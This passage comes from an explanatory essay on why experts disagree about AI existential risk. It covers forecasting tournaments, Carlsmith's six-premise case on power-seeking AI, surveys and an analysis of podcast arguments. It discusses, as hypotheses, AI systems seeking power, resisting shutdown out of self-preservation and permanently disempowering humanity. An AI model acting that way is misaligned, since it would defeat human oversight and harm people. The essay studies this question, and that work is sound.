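| Sceptics | The development of lethal technologies, and harmful attempts by AI systems to gain power |
| Neither group | Near-term economic effects, and progress in many ordinary AI capabilities |

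Research that answered one group's main question might therefore not change the other group's estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives numerical examples of how much the better questions could change an estimate. A worried person whose estimate is 25% might give a 20% chance to an event that would lower it to 6.2%, and expect to raise it to 29.7% if the event didn't happen. A sceptic whose estimate is 1% might give a 20% chance to a different event that would raise it to 3.4%, and expect to lower it to 0.4% otherwise. In both examples, the probability-weighted average of the possible later estimates equals the current estimate, as the martingale rule requires.

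Sceptics should think agreement even less likely because they can expect their estimates to rise only so far. A coherent sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance that their estimate will ever reach 20%, whereas someone at 20% can give up to an 80% chance that theirs will one day fall to 0.12%. Both groups should therefore expect that if they ever agree, it will be mainly because the worried group has lowered its estimate.

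Testing these predictions requires asking the same people again after a crux has resolved, to see whether the sceptics changed their estimates as they had said they would. The institute has also looked for better cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to draw up simple networks of events informative about AI risk, so that a forecaster could consider how one event would change the chances of the next.

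### Six premises instead of one number

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a smaller test of whether people agree after considering the same arguments. He divided the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each assuming that the ones before it are true, and gave every premise a probability:

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable and can plan strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% |
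| They will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% |
| Such behaviour will lead to humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

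Multiplying the first four gives about 14%, which Hadshar compares with the tournament's estimates of an AI catastrophe. Multiplying all six gives about 5%.

Reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities. Thorstad's overall figure was 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave more than 77%, a difference of a factor of nearly four million. To reach these figures by giving all six premises the same probability, Thorstad would have had to give each about 8% and Soares about 96%.

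Much smaller differences also compound. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80% reaches an overall estimate of 26%, while someone who gives each 50% reaches 1.6%. Two people can therefore seem to disagree only moderately about each premise and still reach very different estimates. They would see this if they discussed the premises separately, although neither might find an obvious mistake in any of the other's probabilities.

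In the adversarial collaboration, both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100, so the sceptics' much lower risk estimates had to come from later steps, such as whether AI systems would seek power and whether they could defeat human resistance. With a deadline as early as 2070, whether powerful AI arrives in time can matter much more.

The reviews only partly test whether a shared survey produces agreement. The reviewers considered one long argument, which mostly gave reasons to expect danger, and they brought very different knowledge to it. We would also need their estimates from before they read the argument to know whether it brought those estimates closer together.

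### What surveys and public debates add

Most survey respondents have not spent weeks studying the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found that their answers formed two clusters. One group saw future AI as a tool that people could control and switch off, while the other saw it as an agent that might develop its own drives for power and self-preservation.

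Many respondents did not know the basic arguments. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from shutdown. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term, and 33% were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were generally the least familiar with such ideas.

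This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and they made up only about 9% of respondents. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the respondents' views may not be typical of the field.

The two clusters are also less opposed than they sound. About 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can think a 20% estimate is far too high and still consider a 1% risk a good reason for concern.

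Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what people say in public. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The models sorted each premise into one of five types and compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, including those of speakers who had never met. The table shows the results for existential risk:

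| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present and past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining type, definitions, accounted for about 4% of the basic disagreements. Optimists and pessimists thus disagreed much more about causes and forecasts than one would expect from how often they mentioned these subjects. Their disagreements seldom arose because one side cared less about human extinction. In the models' comparison of the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

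Podcast guests may not give all their real reasons, and the models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and both accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later classification of disagreements. The finding is more convincing because the results of the adversarial collaboration also supported it.

### Changes in people and changes in the sample

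A survey's median can move even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 experts put a risk at 1% and 40 put it at 5%, so the median is 1%. If 40 of the first group and 11 of the second drop out, the median rises to 5%. This is a practical concern because 51% of the tournament's experts dropped out. To measure persuasion, researchers have to compare each person's earlier and later estimates.

In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% both times. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues to the second survey instead of two, so we can't tell directly from the results how far any individual researcher had moved.

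Researchers can better measure how experts' estimates change by questioning the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for this purpose in November 2025. Researchers running such a panel still need to report who has dropped out, and they can't show that a particular argument changed participants' estimates unless they also ask for reasons or control what participants read.

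Individuals' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive do change a lot. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave 2050 as her median date for AI that would transform the economy, and two years later she moved it to 2040. An earlier date does not necessarily mean a higher estimate of risk. Someone who expects AI ten years sooner may worry more because there is less time to prepare, but they could also have learned that the systems will be easier to control than they thought.

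### Testing four explanations

Experts might disagree because their priors differ, because they weigh the same arguments differently, because some of them don't know the arguments, or because of social pressure and motivated reasoning. The studies support some of these explanations more than others.

In the adversarial collaboration, the gap between the two groups stayed almost the same in log-odds, which is consistent with their having different priors. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction improbable. The worried group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had wiped out less intelligent ones. In the persuasion tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their estimates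 partly reflected a general sense of how dangerous the world is.

There is also direct evidence that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration weighed arguments differently. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and the worried group gave them more. If both groups had started at 0.1%, the worried participants would have had to give everything they knew a combined likelihood ratio of about 330 to reach 25%, while the sceptics' ratio would have been 1. If both had weighed everything alike, their starting odds would have had to differ by the same factor. We can't tell which happened from their final estimates, because either explanation, or a mixture of the two, could produce them.

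Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants for their starting estimates and then for the likelihood ratio they assign to each argument. The answers would be rough, and participants might choose them to justify the estimates they already held, but the answers would still help them decide what to discuss next.

Unequal knowledge explains disagreement in the surveys better than in the adversarial collaboration. Field's respondents often hadn't encountered the basic ideas, and some participants in the larger tournament never had a proper discussion. Both groups might have agreed more if they had learned more. But the sceptics in the collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain their opponents' case, so ignorance of the main arguments can't account for most of their disagreement. They may still have lacked technical experience that would have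 changed how they judged those arguments.

Social and motivational causes are the hardest to test. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a change among thoughtful peers as a sign of important new information. It could also be because people want to agree with their friends or colleagues. An experiment could test these explanations by showing some participants only their peers' new estimates and others only the reasons for them. If only the estimates changed participants' views, that would suggest deference or conformity. Varying whether participants believed their peers had new information would then help distinguish the two.
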